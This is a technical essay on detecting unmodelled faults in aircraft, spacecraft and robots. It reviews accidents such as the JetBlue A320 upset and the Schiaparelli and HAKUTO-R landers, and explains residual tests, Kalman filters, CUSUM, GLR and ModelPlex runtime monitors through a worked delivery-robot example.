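A particle strike is also the leading explanation for a more recent accident. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air between Cancún and Newark when its nose dropped. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. These figures come from the preliminary findings of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), available on the independent archive NTSB Reports (2025).

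The A320's elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) move the surfaces that control pitch and roll. JetBlue reported a fault in the second ELAC and replaced that computer, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries*. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation agency BEA, reports that the aircraft pitched down for 4 to 5 seconds, probably during a switchover between ELACs.

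On 28 November, Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt flight control data and recalled about 6,000 aircraft. Those running version L104 of the ELAC software had to go back to the previous version, L103+. European and American regulators required the change the same day.

This type of corruption is a single-event upset, in which one high-energy particle flips a bit in a computer's memory or processor from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. A single flip can change a value greatly. In eight-bit binary, 5 is 00000101, and flipping the first bit gives 10000101, which is 133. The particle usually doesn't damage the chip, so the fault may leave no trace once the computer overwrites the value.

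Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains the usual defences against bit flips. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that help to detect and repair a flip, but it does not protect data inside the processor. The main defence is to have several computers do the same calculation. If three computers calculate elevator commands of 1, 1 and 9 degrees, a voter passes on the majority value of 1. Software can use the same idea within one computer. The landing gear software of the Airbus A380, which Daniels worked on, kept three copies of all critical data and restored any copy that disagreed with the other two.

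Voting works well against a random flip because the same flip is unlikely to happen in two computers at once. It does not protect against a design flaw that all the computers share, such as the one in the filter on Flight 72. If they all receive the same false data, they can all vote for the same wrong command.

The Sun's role in the JetBlue accident is in doubt. *Single Event Upset*, from the Belgian solar research centre SIDC, notes that no solar proton event was under way on 30 October and gives a cosmic ray from outside the solar system as the more likely cause. A powerful solar storm arrived in November, almost two weeks after the accident.

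The evidence that a particle of any kind was the cause is indirect. According to the SIDC, Airbus tested possible causes on a simulator connected to real aircraft components and ruled out all of them except a single-event upset. This is useful evidence, but it does not rule out causes that Airbus did not test.

The NTSB released its preliminary report on 29 January 2026, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. The text on NTSB Reports calls the ELAC software design a "possible contributing factor" and does not mention radiation. The inquiry was still open in May 2026, when Daniels wrote that Airbus had released no further information.

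If Airbus is right, the unstated assumption was that some piece of data would not change between being stored and being used. The computer registered a fault, but investigators have not published which check detected it or why this did not prevent the pitch-down. Daniels suspects, though he says this is a guess, that version L104 added a function that no other channel cross-checked, and that it did not keep triple copies of the critical data. If he is right, either cross-checking or triple copies might have caught the error.

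### Sensor or model

Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R both crashed without a broken part, and both altimeters were right. Both design teams had assumed that a mismatch between the altimeter and the computer's own estimate would come from a faulty altimeter, but they chose opposite responses. Schiaparelli's computer used the radar data despite the mismatch, while HAKUTO-R's discarded the rangefinder data.

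The reason a mismatch is ambiguous can be written in one line. Suppose the sensor's reading is the true value plus a sensor error s, and the model's prediction is the true value plus a model error m. The residual is then

r = s − m

and the true value cancels out. When HAKUTO-R crossed the cliff, the residual was about +3 km. An altimeter that read 3 km too high would have produced it (s = 3, m = 0), and so would an estimate that was 3 km too low (s = 0, m = −3). The second explanation was correct, but no threshold on r could have distinguished it from the first.

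Rejecting the outlier would have been right on Flight 72, where the sensor data really was false. It might also have been right on ispace's next mission, whose lander crashed in June 2025. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* reports that the company's investigation found a problem with an altitude sensor. A rule that always favors the model, or always favors the sensor, will therefore fail in some cases. To choose between them, the computer needs another source of information, such as a map or a physical limit. Formal methods of fault isolation use such sources systematically.

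In at least three of the accidents, the software detected something wrong before the harm occurred. Schiaparelli's comparison failed more than 40 seconds before impact, and HAKUTO-R's filter reacted when the lander passed over the cliff. On Flight 72, the pilots received repeated warnings for two minutes, but none included an instruction to switch off the faulty air data unit. When another Qantas A330 had the same type of fault in December 2008, its crew followed new instructions from Airbus and switched the unit off after 28 seconds, and the aircraft did not pitch down. Better fallback design, which determines the response to an alarm, would probably have helped more than a more sensitive detector.

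All four cases also involved earlier changes. ispace moved its landing site, and Airbus replaced a filter. Schiaparelli's managers dropped redundant electronics partway through the project because money was short, and the JetBlue aircraft was running a recent software release. Late changes are a plausible risk, but we cannot conclude from these four cases that they cause such accidents, because many successful projects also change late and none of those are included here.

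### What four accidents cannot show about frequency

These cases are included because something went wrong and investigators published detailed findings. They cannot show how often unmodelled faults occur or what share cause harm. They also leave out flights on which a similar filter correctly rejected a broken sensor, so they cannot show whether such filters do more harm than good.

Only the Qantas investigation gives a usable count of operating hours. The ATSB found one pitch-down of this kind in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the closely related A340, or about 3.6 per 100 million hours. It concluded that this rate was within the certification guidance for a hazardous event, which allows at most 10 per 100 million hours.

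However, one event is very little evidence. If such events occur independently at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.09 to 20 per 100 million hours, so the true rate could be twice the limit or far below it. Even this interval understates the uncertainty, because investigators calculated the rate only after an accident alerted them to the flaw. The rate also covers only one flaw in one family of aircraft.

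Less serious events are easy to miss. In September 2006, the same air data unit had produced similar false values for 30 minutes on the same aircraft. The flight path did not change, routine tests found nothing wrong and nobody investigated further. The ATSB considered this reasonable at the time. According to Tolker-Nielsen, if the flag from Schiaparelli's sensor had lasted only 15 milliseconds, the other root causes the inquiry identified would probably never have come to light.

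## Comparing predictions with measurements and deciding when to raise an alarm

The computers on Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R compared a measured altitude with a calculated one and followed crude rules when the two disagreed. A better monitor needs a residual that responds more to faults than to noise, and a sound rule for deciding when it justifies an alarm. *UAV-SEAD* lists state observers, parity equations and parameter estimation as three common techniques for generating the residual. The rules for raising an alarm come mostly from statistics.

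### Observers and the Kalman filter

The delivery robot has so far predicted each speed from the previous speed reading. This is simple, but one noisy reading spoils the next prediction. A state observer instead keeps a running estimate x̂ of the system's state and corrects it at every step. If y(k) stands for the sensor readings at step k, and the matrix C converts a state into the readings it should produce, the observer calculates

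r(k) = y(k) − C x̂(k)

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L r(k)

The first line is the residual. The second moves the estimate forward using the healthy model, A and B, and adds a correction equal to the residual scaled by a gain L, which designers choose. A larger gain makes the estimate follow the sensors more closely and rely less on the model.

The gain L changes how a fault appears in the residual. For the robot, A and C are both 1 and Bu is 0.1u. With L = 1, the observer resets its estimate to each reading, and the worn brake produces the same residual as before, 0.06 m/s at a command of −2 m/s². With L = 0.2, the fault still adds 0.06 m/s to the error at each step, but the correction removes only a fifth of the accumulated error. The residual climbs towards 0.06/0.2, or 0.3 m/s, and reaches 0.2 m/s after five steps. The noise in the residual also grows, though by less, and successive residuals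 become strongly correlated.

A sensor fault, by contrast, corrupts the readings directly. If the robot's speed sensor suddenly reads 0.3 m/s too high, the residual jumps to 0.3 m/s. The observer with L = 0.2 then adjusts its estimate to the false readings, and the residual falls below 0.1 m/s within five steps, so a monitor that doesn't detect the fault early may miss it entirely.

The Kalman filter is an observer that calculates its own gain from the amount of noise the designers expect. They supply a covariance Q for random disturbances to the motion and a covariance R for sensor noise. Before each reading, the filter predicts the state, x̂⁻, and the uncertainty of that prediction, P⁻ = A P Aᵀ + Q, where P is the uncertainty left after the previous reading. It then calculates

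ν(k) = y(k) − C x̂⁻(k)

S(k) = C P⁻(k) Cᵀ + R

K(k) = P⁻(k) Cᵀ S(k)⁻¹

The innovation ν is the measurement minus the prediction, and S is its expected covariance. The new estimate is x̂⁻ + Kν. If the model is correct and the noise is Gaussian with the stated covariances, the innovations have zero mean and covariance S, and are independent from one step to the next. A departure from any of these properties is evidence of a fault or a wrong model.

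The innovation covariance S comes entirely from the model and the designers' noise figures, so it does not grow when the filter starts to perform badly. Designers who set the process noise covariance Q high as a precaution also lose sensitivity to faults. Khushivant (2026), in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection*, notes that a Kalman filter absorbs a weak fault signal when the signal is about as large as the assumed disturbances.

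### Parity relations

A parity relation is an equation that the readings of a healthy system must satisfy, whatever state the system is in. The robot's original residual is an example. Two successive readings should be v and v + 0.1u, so subtracting one from the other removes the unknown speed:

y(k+1) − y(k) − 0.1u(k) = 0

For larger systems, engineers stack the readings from several steps into one column Y and the commands into another, U. The healthy model gives Y = O x + T U, where x is the starting state and the matrices O and T follow from A, B and C. They then find a row of numbers w such that wO = 0. The residual w(Y − TU) does not depend on x, so it should be zero apart from noise. For the robot, O is a column of two ones and w is (−1, 1).

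Parity relations can also connect different sensors at the same moment. In *A Framework for Diagnosis of Critical Faults in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Hansen, Blanke and Adrian (2014) estimated the airspeed of the Banshee, a small drone that the Danish Navy flies for target practice. They made one estimate from a pitot tube, which measures the pressure of the oncoming air, another from satellite positioning corrected for wind, and a third from engine speed. Each residual was the difference between two of the estimates. On one recorded flight, ice clogged the pitot tube, the measured airspeed fell, and the autopilot sped the drone up in response. A clogged tube disturbs both residuals that use its reading but should leave the third near zero.

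The three estimates were not fully independent, however. The software used the pitot reading to estimate the wind and to correct the engine-based figure, so a false reading could gradually introduce errors into both. Hansen and colleagues therefore froze these calculations as soon as an alarm occurred, and accepted that the frozen estimates would become less reliable over time.

Parameter estimation uses the same comparison to estimate a physical quantity. For the robot, this is the brake strength b, fitted to the measured changes in speed. After n steps at −2 m/s², the standard error of the estimate is 0.05/(0.2√n), or about 0.09 after eight steps and 0.06 after twenty. A mechanic can interpret an estimate of 0.70 more easily than a residual, but the method requires someone to have anticipated that the brake's strength could change.

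### Removing disturbances without removing faults

Hills also produce residuals, and no operator wants an alarm at each one. Suppose that several residuals, collected in a column r, respond to a disturbance d and a fault f as

r = G_d d + G_f f + noise

If designers know G_d, they can choose a combination w with wG_d = 0, which removes the disturbance from wr regardless of its size. An unknown input observer, which Samy and Postlethwaite mention in a 2008 study of drone sensors, builds this cancellation into the observer.

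For the robot, the designers can subtract the average residual during coasting from the average during the stop that follows. This cancels the effect of a steady hill but still leaves 0.06 m/s from the worn brake. If a brake pad instead sticks and constantly slows the robot by 0.6 m/s², the residual is −0.06 m/s in both periods and the subtraction gives zero. The subtraction removes this fault's effect too because a dragging pad slows the robot exactly as a steady uphill slope does.

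In the equation, this happens whenever G_f is a multiple of G_d. Designers can check for this in advance and keep a second residual that still responds, but only for faults they have listed. Each disturbance they cancel also leaves fewer independent combinations in which an unexpected fault could appear, so it is better to cancel only those that cause real trouble.

Venkataraman and Seiler, in *Model-Based Detection and Isolation of Rudder Faults for a Small UAS*, distinguished faults from gusts by their pattern. In their simulations, one half of a small aircraft's split rudder stuck. A rudder stuck to the left raised the sideslip and roll rate and lowered the yaw rate, while a gust affected these three measurements with different timing. Their alarm required the residuals for all three to cross their thresholds in the rudder's pattern for five samples in a row, or a tenth of a second. This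 is a sensible way to avoid false alarms from turbulence, but an unmodelled fault with a different pattern would not trigger the alarm.

Feedback also hid the stuck rudder. The controller deflected the healthy half of the rudder in the opposite direction, and about 35 seconds after the fault the flight measurements were back to normal. The monitor had to detect the fault from the brief disturbance before then, because its model contained a copy of the controller and received only the pilot's targets. If the model had received the actual rudder commands, its predictions would have continued to differ from the measurements, because the controller was commanding a large deflection while the aircraft flew straight.

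### Alarms only when nothing allowed fits the data

Some designers can put limits on a disturbance but have no reliable probabilities for it. A set-based method then tracks every state that is consistent with the limits. If X(k) is the set of possible states, D the allowed disturbances and N the allowed sensor errors, the next set is

X(k+1) = {A x + B u(k) + d : x ∈ X(k), d ∈ D} ∩ {x : y(k+1) − C x ∈ N}

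The monitor compares the set of states the system could have reached with the set of states that could have produced the new reading. It raises an alarm only when the two sets do not overlap, which means that no allowed disturbance explains the data. If the limits on disturbances are correct, the monitor raises no false alarms.

Suppose the robot's designers set limits on its errors instead of treating them as random. A slope may change the acceleration by up to 0.6 m/s² either way, and a speed reading may be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s. If the brake fails to 50% on level ground, the robot slows at 1.0 m/s² under its hardest braking command, but the model's minimum is 1.4 m/s². The robot's speed therefore moves 0.04 m/s further outside the allowed range at every step. The monitor has to allow for an error of 0.05 m/s in each of the two readings it compares, and the actual errors can hide another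 0.05 m/s each. In the worst case, the alarm comes once the speed is more than 0.20 m/s outside the range, which happens at the sixth step.

The brake at 70% never causes an alarm on level ground because it slows the robot at 1.4 m/s², exactly as a healthy brake would on the steepest allowed hill. A statistical test could flag this pattern, since a hill that steep is unlikely at every stop, but a set-based method does not use probabilities.

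### A lost aileron on a target drone

Hansen and Blanke (2013), in *Control Surface Fault Diagnosis with Specified Detection Probability*, tested residuals on telemetry from a Banshee that crashed. Their model of normal behaviour was simple. For instance, it predicted the roll rate by multiplying the commanded deflection of the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft) by one number and adding another. The software adjusted these numbers in flight to suit the individual aircraft, but stopped when the residual changed abruptly so that it would not learn the damaged aircraft's behaviour as normal. This precaution works for sudden faults, but if wear develops slowly enough, the software could still learn it as normal and raise no alarm.

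During the flight, the drone lost control of an aileron. Shortly before the flight ended, it rolled right while the autopilot commanded a left roll. The test had crossed its threshold 12 to 14 seconds before control was lost, which Hansen and Blanke think could have given the operator time to release the parachute. Nobody knows when the fault began, so the detection delay is unknown. On another flight, an aileron's servo slipped in its gears, but the drone kept flying. Hansen and colleagues could estimate when that fault occurred, and the alarm came about 20 seconds after it because the test needed a long window of data.

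The false alarm figures are less certain. For a threshold of 50, the 2013 paper estimates a probability of 0.0001 per test value from two healthy flights, and the 2014 paper estimates 0.0005 from three. With one test per second, these would mean a false alarm every 2.8 hours or every 33 minutes if the values were independent, but they are not, because neighbouring windows share most of their data. Two or three flights are also too few to measure such a rare event well.

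### One residual at a time

The simplest rule, which statisticians call a Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single residual is too large. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021), it maximises the chance of an alarm at the moment a change occurs, but it ignores earlier evidence.

Checking each residual against a threshold suits large, sudden faults. If the wheel sensor starts missing a quarter of its pulses while the robot is cruising at 1.5 m/s, the reading drops by 0.375 m/s in one step, or 7.5 standard deviations of the normal error. The worn brake shifts the residual by only 1.2 standard deviations. If the designers will accept one false alarm in about 2,260 braking steps, the threshold must be 3.33 standard deviations, or 0.17 m/s. Under hard braking with the worn brake, the residual exceeds that threshold about once in 60 steps.

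When there are several sensors, the chi-square test combines their innovations into one number:

q(k) = ν(k)ᵀ S(k)⁻¹ ν(k)

Multiplying by S⁻¹ gives less weight to noisy sensors and accounts for errors that usually occur together. With one measurement, q is the squared residual divided by its variance. In a healthy system with m independent measurements, q follows the chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom. With three measurements, q exceeds 16.3 about once in a thousand steps. Monitors can also sum q over several steps, in which case the degrees of freedom are summed too.

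The summed chi-square test can be used without specifying the direction of a fault, which is useful when nobody has described the fault, but it discards the sign of the residual. Over 20 hard-braking steps, with a false alarm probability of one in a thousand, it detects the worn brake a little under 60% of the time. A test that adds up the signed residuals and checks only for weak braking detects it about 99% of the time.

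All these thresholds assume normally distributed errors. The Banshee's residuals were much closer to a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails. If the robot's errors were Laplace-distributed with the same standard deviation, a healthy residual would cross the 3.33 limit about once in 220 steps, ten times as often as planned. Conformal thresholds avoid assuming a normal distribution by using ranked data from healthy operation.

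### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, in 1954. At each step it adds the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more likely the new residual is under the fault than under healthy operation. If the total falls below zero, the test resets it to zero, so a long healthy period cannot build up a large negative total that would delay detection of a later fault.

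For a shift of known size in normally distributed errors, the calculation reduces to subtracting half the shift from each residual:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − K)

Here z is the residual in standard deviations, S is now the running total, and K is the reference value. The robot raises the alarm when S reaches a threshold H. The worn brake shifts the residual by 1.2 standard deviations, so K is half that, 0.6. This means the robot subtracts 0.03 m/s from each residual and, with H = 5, raises the alarm when the total reaches 0.25 m/s.

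Suppose seven residuals in a row are 0.02, −0.04, 0.08, 0.11, 0.05, 0.09 and 0.08 m/s. The running total after each one is 0, 0, 0.05, 0.13, 0.15, 0.21 and 0.26, so the detector raises the alarm at the seventh. None of these residuals crosses the single-step threshold of 0.17.

The robot should run this test only while it is braking, because the residuals from coasting would bring the total back down between stops. Tests that add up residuals cannot detect a fault that leaves no residual.

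### The robot's delay and false alarms

David Siegmund derived a simple approximation for the average number of steps before a CUSUM alarm. Sandeep and Mukhopadhyay (2024), in *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of CUSUM Chart*, give it as

N = (e^(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

where b = H + 1.166 and Δ is the average amount by which the shift exceeds K. The constant 1.166 corrects for the total usually overshooting the threshold a little.

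With the worn brake, Δ = 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6. For H = 5, b is 6.166 and 2Δb is 7.40, so the average delay is (0.0006 + 7.40 − 1)/0.72, or 8.9 steps. With a healthy brake, Δ = −0.6, so the exponential becomes e^7.40, about 1,635, and N is 2,259 steps. With H = 10, N is 17.2 steps for the worn brake and about 915,900 for the healthy one. When Δ is zero, the formula is undefined, and *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components* (Chen, Yang and Yao, 2018) gives (H + 1.166)² instead.

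| Brake strength | Shift at −2 m/s², in standard deviations | Average steps to alarm, H = 5 | Average steps to alarm, H = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 2,259 | 915,900 |
| 92.5% | 0.3 | 199 | 4,469 |
| 85% | 0.6 | 38 | 125 |
| 70% | 1.2 | 8.9 | 17.2 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |

Siegmund's formula can be checked against values that the software company SAS publishes, which were computed by a more exact numerical method. For K = 0.5 and H = 5, the SAS table gives 930.89 steps between false alarms and a delay of 10.38 steps for a shift of one standard deviation. The formula gives 938 and 10.3. It is less accurate for large shifts, giving a delay of 2.4 steps at three standard deviations compared with 2.57 in the table, but an error of that size hardly matters here.

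A healthy robot takes 10 steps to stop from 2 m/s at full braking. If it makes 100 such stops a day, H = 5 produces a false alarm about every 2.3 days and H = 10 about every two and a half years. With the worn brake, a stop takes about 14 steps, so the lower threshold will usually raise an alarm during the first hard stop and the higher one during the second. The delay is worth accepting for 400 times fewer false alarms, provided the robot gets a second hard stop. If the first hard stop is for the pallet, even the lower threshold raises an alarm only at about the moment of impact.

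These are averages, and the time to a false alarm varies widely. It roughly follows an exponential distribution, so with H = 5 there is a 36% chance of a false alarm on the first day.

The same test also detects a fault it was not designed for. Under hard braking, the wheel sensor that misses a quarter of its pulses shifts the residual by one standard deviation, and the test with H = 5 raises an alarm in about 12 steps. The earlier monitor misdiagnosed this fault as a brake at 75%. To catch faults that make braking look too strong, the robot needs a second CUSUM for negative residuals, but adding it halves the time between false alarms.

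### How much delay a false alarm limit costs

Raising the alarm threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. In simulations of a drone with a faulty gyroscope, Samy and Postlethwaite compared averaged squared residuals with a fixed threshold. The monitor missed two of the six faults, both small drifts, and gave false alarms for about 0.1% of the time before the faults. A modified average that damped brief spikes found all six faults without false alarms, but at the lowest noise level it increased the average detection delay from 0.72 to 1.30 seconds.

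Gary Lorden asked how small the delay could be for a given limit on false alarms. Much of his early work on such problems grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. No rule is best for every possible starting time of a fault, so he judged each rule T by its worst case:

WADD(T) = sup_n ess sup E_n[(T − n)⁺ | X₁, …, X_(n−1)]

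Lorden's worst-case delay is the detection delay averaged over the data that follow the start of the fault, when the fault begins at the least favourable step n and after the least favourable earlier data X. Lorden then looked for the rule with the smallest worst-case delay among those whose average time to a false alarm is at least a chosen value γ.

The answer is CUSUM. As *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025) recounts, Lorden showed in 1971 that it becomes optimal as the false alarm limit gets stricter, and George Moustakides proved in 1986 that it is exactly optimal for every limit. For strict limits, the delay grows as

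delay ≈ ln γ / I

where I is the average evidence per step, half the square of the shift. For the worn brake, I is 0.72. Doubling the time between false alarms therefore costs ln 2/0.72, or just under one extra step. For a shift half as large, it costs almost four.

The theorem applies only when the residuals are independent and the designers know their distribution before and after the fault. Tze Leung Lai showed in 1998 that a version of CUSUM remains nearly optimal for many kinds of dependent data, but that version still requires a description of the fault. For an unmodelled fault, CUSUM is a good test but is not guaranteed to be the best one.

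### Faults of unknown size

A CUSUM tuned for one fault is slow to respond to a smaller one. At −1 m/s², the worn brake shifts the residual by only 0.6 standard deviations, which equals K. The total then has no upward drift and crosses the threshold only by chance. With H = 5 this takes 38 steps on average, while a gentle stop from 2 m/s lasts only about 28. For shifts smaller than K, delays grow quickly, as the row for the 92.5% brake shows.

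The generalized likelihood ratio test, or GLR, tries every possible size and starting time and keeps the combination that fits best. For a shift in normally distributed residuals with standard deviation σ, its statistic is

g(k) = max over j ≤ k of (r(j) + … + r(k))² / (2σ²(k − j + 1))

With the worn brake, eight hard-braking steps total 0.48 m/s on average, which the formula converts to 5.8. The 28 steps of the gentle stop total 0.84 m/s and give 5.0. The test therefore accumulates similar evidence from both stops without retuning. It takes more computing because the software must generally recalculate the sum for every possible start, so engineers usually search only a recent window. Trying many explanations also makes noise more likely to be mistaken for a fault, so the test needs a higher threshold. The Banshee monitor used a windowed GLR test with a formula for Laplace errors.

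*Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) offers a simpler option, tuning an ordinary CUSUM for the hardest fault in a chosen range. In its simulations of a shifted mean, this detected small shifts much sooner than GLR did. The robot starts to hit the pallet when its brake falls below about 83%, so its designers can naturally take that as the smallest fault in their range. A brake at 83% produces a shift of 0.67 standard deviations, so K should be 0.33. Raising H to 8.2 keeps false alarms at one in about 2,260 steps. By Siegmund's formula, the delay falls from 29 steps to 24 for the 83% brake and rises only from 8.9 to 10.1 for the 70% brake.

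Asking how large a loss of performance would be dangerous seems a better starting point for unmodelled faults than guessing which part will break. Designers may not know what will go wrong with the braking, but they can often work out how much lost braking would be dangerous.

### Model error that looks like a fault

CUSUM adds up any persistent difference, including one caused by a slightly wrong model. If a heavy parcel reduces the deceleration to 92.5% of the command while the brake is healthy, the residual shifts by 0.3 standard deviations. With H = 5, CUSUM then raises an alarm every 199 braking steps on average, or after fewer than 20 hard stops. A downhill slope of less than one degree would have the same effect.

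Raising the threshold H reduces alarms from model error much less than alarms from noise. Going from H = 5 to H = 10 makes alarms from noise alone about 400 times rarer, but alarms from the heavy parcel only about 22 times rarer. If the model error exceeds K, the total rises steadily, and a higher threshold only delays the alarm.

Raising K is more effective. If the designers want to tolerate a shift of 0.3 and detect one of 1.2, they can set K halfway between, at 0.75. With H = 10, the parcel then causes an alarm about every 57,000 steps instead of every 4,469, while the delay in detecting the 70% brake rises from 17 steps to 22. But detecting the 85% brake takes 537 steps instead of 125. Because small faults and small model errors look alike, a test that tolerates the errors will be slow to detect the faults.

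Correlated residuals cause a similar problem. If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.5, and this halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be for independent residuals. A rough calculation suggests that false alarms would then be more than ten times as frequent as Siegmund's formula predicts. Hansen and Blanke found strong correlation in the Banshee's residuals, which they attributed to the simple model. They removed most of it by predicting each residual from the previous five and testing the prediction errors instead. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) recommends first choosing K large enough to keep the total from growing without limit in healthy operation, then setting the threshold for the desired false alarm rate.

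Khushivant shows that CUSUM can perform badly on real data. He applied the test to vibration measurements from 18 flights by a six-rotor drone, 12 of them with a chipped propeller blade. CUSUM detected all 12 faults, but it also raised an alarm on all six healthy flights. Detection took 15.8 windows of data on average. Khushivant converts this to about 21 seconds, but each window overlaps the previous one by half, so the true delay is nearer 11 seconds.

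He blames having no way to reset the test during long monitoring. Model error may also have contributed, because he judged each flight against a model of healthy vibration built from the other flights. Any small, constant difference between one healthy flight and the rest would have accumulated, just as the effect of the robot's parcel does. A likelihood ratio test with a majority vote over each flight did far better, detecting all 12 faults and raising one false alarm. However, he had fitted that test to recordings of chipped blades, so its result is little evidence of how well it would detect a fault that nobody has recorded.

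## Checking a verified model against the running system

CUSUM and the other residual tests use thresholds set by a chosen false-alarm rate. An alarm shows that the delivery robot no longer behaves as expected, but not whether its safety proof still applies. Other monitors derive their test from the verified model. If the model sets hard limits, each new reading is either possible or impossible under it. If the model only gives probabilities, almost no reading is impossible, so the monitor has to collect evidence over many steps.

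### Turning a proof into a test

*ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives a run-time monitor from a model that engineers have already proved safe. The model states which commands the controller may choose and gives differential equations for how the machine moves between decisions. The monitor checks the coverage premise for the machine's behaviour so far.

A monitor that checks only the safety rule reacts too late, as in the collision with the pallet. These proofs also use an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every control cycle preserves. Mitsch and Platzer point out that monitoring the invariant is also too late. Once it is false, the proof no longer shows that the controller can keep the machine safe. The monitor needs to react to a departure from the model while the invariant still holds.

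They derive the test in four steps:

1. Engineers prove that *every* run of the model from a permitted starting state is safe.
2. The monitor needs a different statement, that *at least one* run of the model leads from the previous readings to the current ones.
3. A theorem prover simplifies this statement. It reduces the endless control loop to a single cycle, solves the differential equations and removes every condition that is always true.
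4. The conditions that remain depend on the actual readings. They are plain arithmetic, and they become the test.

The prover also supplies a proof that the test is correct. If the machine starts in a permitted state and every successive pair of readings passes, the current state is safe. This guarantee covers only the present run, but no one has to show in advance that the real machine will always fit the model. The hard reasoning happens before deployment, so the running monitor only has to evaluate a formula.

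### Three monitors for one brake

In the delivery robot example, let d be the distance to the pallet and v the robot's speed. Every 0.1 seconds, the controller chooses an acceleration u between −2 and 1 m/s². A healthy brake stops the robot in v²/4 metres, so the invariant is v² ≤ 4d. The model always permits full braking, but permits any other command only if the invariant will still hold at the next decision.

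The model monitor compares the last two sets of readings. After a time t of at most 0.1 seconds, the new speed v⁺ and distance d⁺ must satisfy

v⁺ = v + ut

d⁺ = d − vt − ut²/2

According to the first equation, full braking slows the robot from 2 m/s to 1.80 m/s in one cycle. With the worn brake, the robot slows only to 1.86 m/s, so with perfect sensors the monitor would raise an alarm at the first update. It would also have raised one during the gentle stop at the kerb earlier in the day, when the model predicted 1.90 m/s and the true speed was 1.93 m/s.

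The controller monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors. Suppose the robot is travelling at 2 m/s, the pallet is 1.1 m away and the controller commands it to coast. At the next decision the pallet would be 0.9 m away, but the robot would need 1.0 m to stop, so the monitor replaces the command with full braking. The monitor is useful when the controller is an unverified neural network. However, it does not check how the robot responds to commands, so it cannot detect the worn brake.

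The prediction monitor predicts one cycle ahead and allows for some difference between the real motion and the model. If the designers allow 0.6 m/s² either way, a coasting robot might speed up to 2.06 m/s in the next cycle, covering 0.203 m, and then need 1.061 m to stop. The prediction monitor therefore rejects coasting once the pallet is closer than 1.26 m, whereas the controller monitor permits it down to 1.20 m. The extra 6 cm is needed because the model monitor can report a deviation only after it has occurred. If the prediction monitor accepted the last command and the deviation stayed within its bound, the invariant still holds when the model monitor raises the alarm.

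But the invariant assumes that the brake will work properly from then on. In the collision with the pallet, the prediction monitor accepts full braking until the third update, when it calculates that the next cycle could break the invariant. By then the pallet is 0.66 m away, but the robot needs 0.89 m to stop with the worn brake. The fallback command is full braking, which the robot is already doing. To avoid this, the designers would have to prove that the emergency stop works with a weaker brake, for example by using the invariant v² ≤ 2.8d for a brake at 70%.

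### Gaps between readings and errors in them

The robot's sensors take ten readings a second and don't measure its motion in between. In principle, the robot could lurch forward and back between two readings that both fit the model. Mitsch and Platzer therefore need a bound on how far the real motion can depart from the modelled motion. With a bound of 0.6 m/s², the speed can be wrong by at most 0.06 m/s within one cycle and the position by at most 3 mm. Without a bound, the monitor still detects deviations present when it takes a reading, but the fallback is a best effort with no guarantee.

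For unmodelled faults, this bound is the weakest part of the method. A snapped brake cable changes the deceleration by 2 m/s² at once, more than three times the allowance in the example. Choosing a bound means claiming to know the worst an unknown fault can do in a tenth of a second. That is easier to defend than a claim to have listed every fault, but it needs its own evidence.

Because of sensor errors, no real pair of readings satisfies the two equations exactly, so a monitor for the exact model would switch to the fallback almost constantly. Mitsch and Platzer therefore include the expected errors in the model. In their main example, a water tank, the measured level may differ from the true level by a fixed amount, the clock may run slow and the valves may deliver more water than commanded. The proof then has to cover all these errors, and the monitor reacts only to larger ones.

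As in the set-based test, this tolerance can hide the worn brake. The monitor allows a discrepancy of 0.10 m/s because each of the two speed readings may be wrong by 0.05 m/s, and the brake causes a discrepancy of only 0.06 m/s. If the sensor's actual errors stay below 0.02 m/s, the monitor never raises an alarm, however often the robot stops. Each check uses a single pair of readings, so small discrepancies do not add up across checks as they do in CUSUM.

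The original method also needs a value for every variable that the model changes, but a delivery robot may have no sensor for some of them, such as brake temperature. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends the method to systems whose sensors measure only part of the state.

### Case studies, from a water tank to Autoware

Mitsch and Platzer built monitors for the water tank and for existing verified models of cruise control, speed-limit control, a ground robot and the European Train Control System. The newer of their two tools automatically generated controller monitors for all of these except the train system, taking between 0.3 and 23 seconds. The monitors were small, with 12 arithmetic and logical operations for the tank and 163 for speed-limit control. Monitors for the complete model were harder to build. The newer tool produced one only for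 the tank, and the older tool's monitor for speed-limit control had 19,850 operations.

These figures measure the work of building a monitor. The only evidence on detection comes from one simulation of the water tank, in which the controller made a decision every two seconds. The controller monitor blocked an unsafe inflow at 4 seconds. A small unplanned inflow began at 12 seconds. The controller monitor alone would have missed it, but the model monitor detected it at the next check, at 14 seconds, early enough for the fallback to prevent an overflow.

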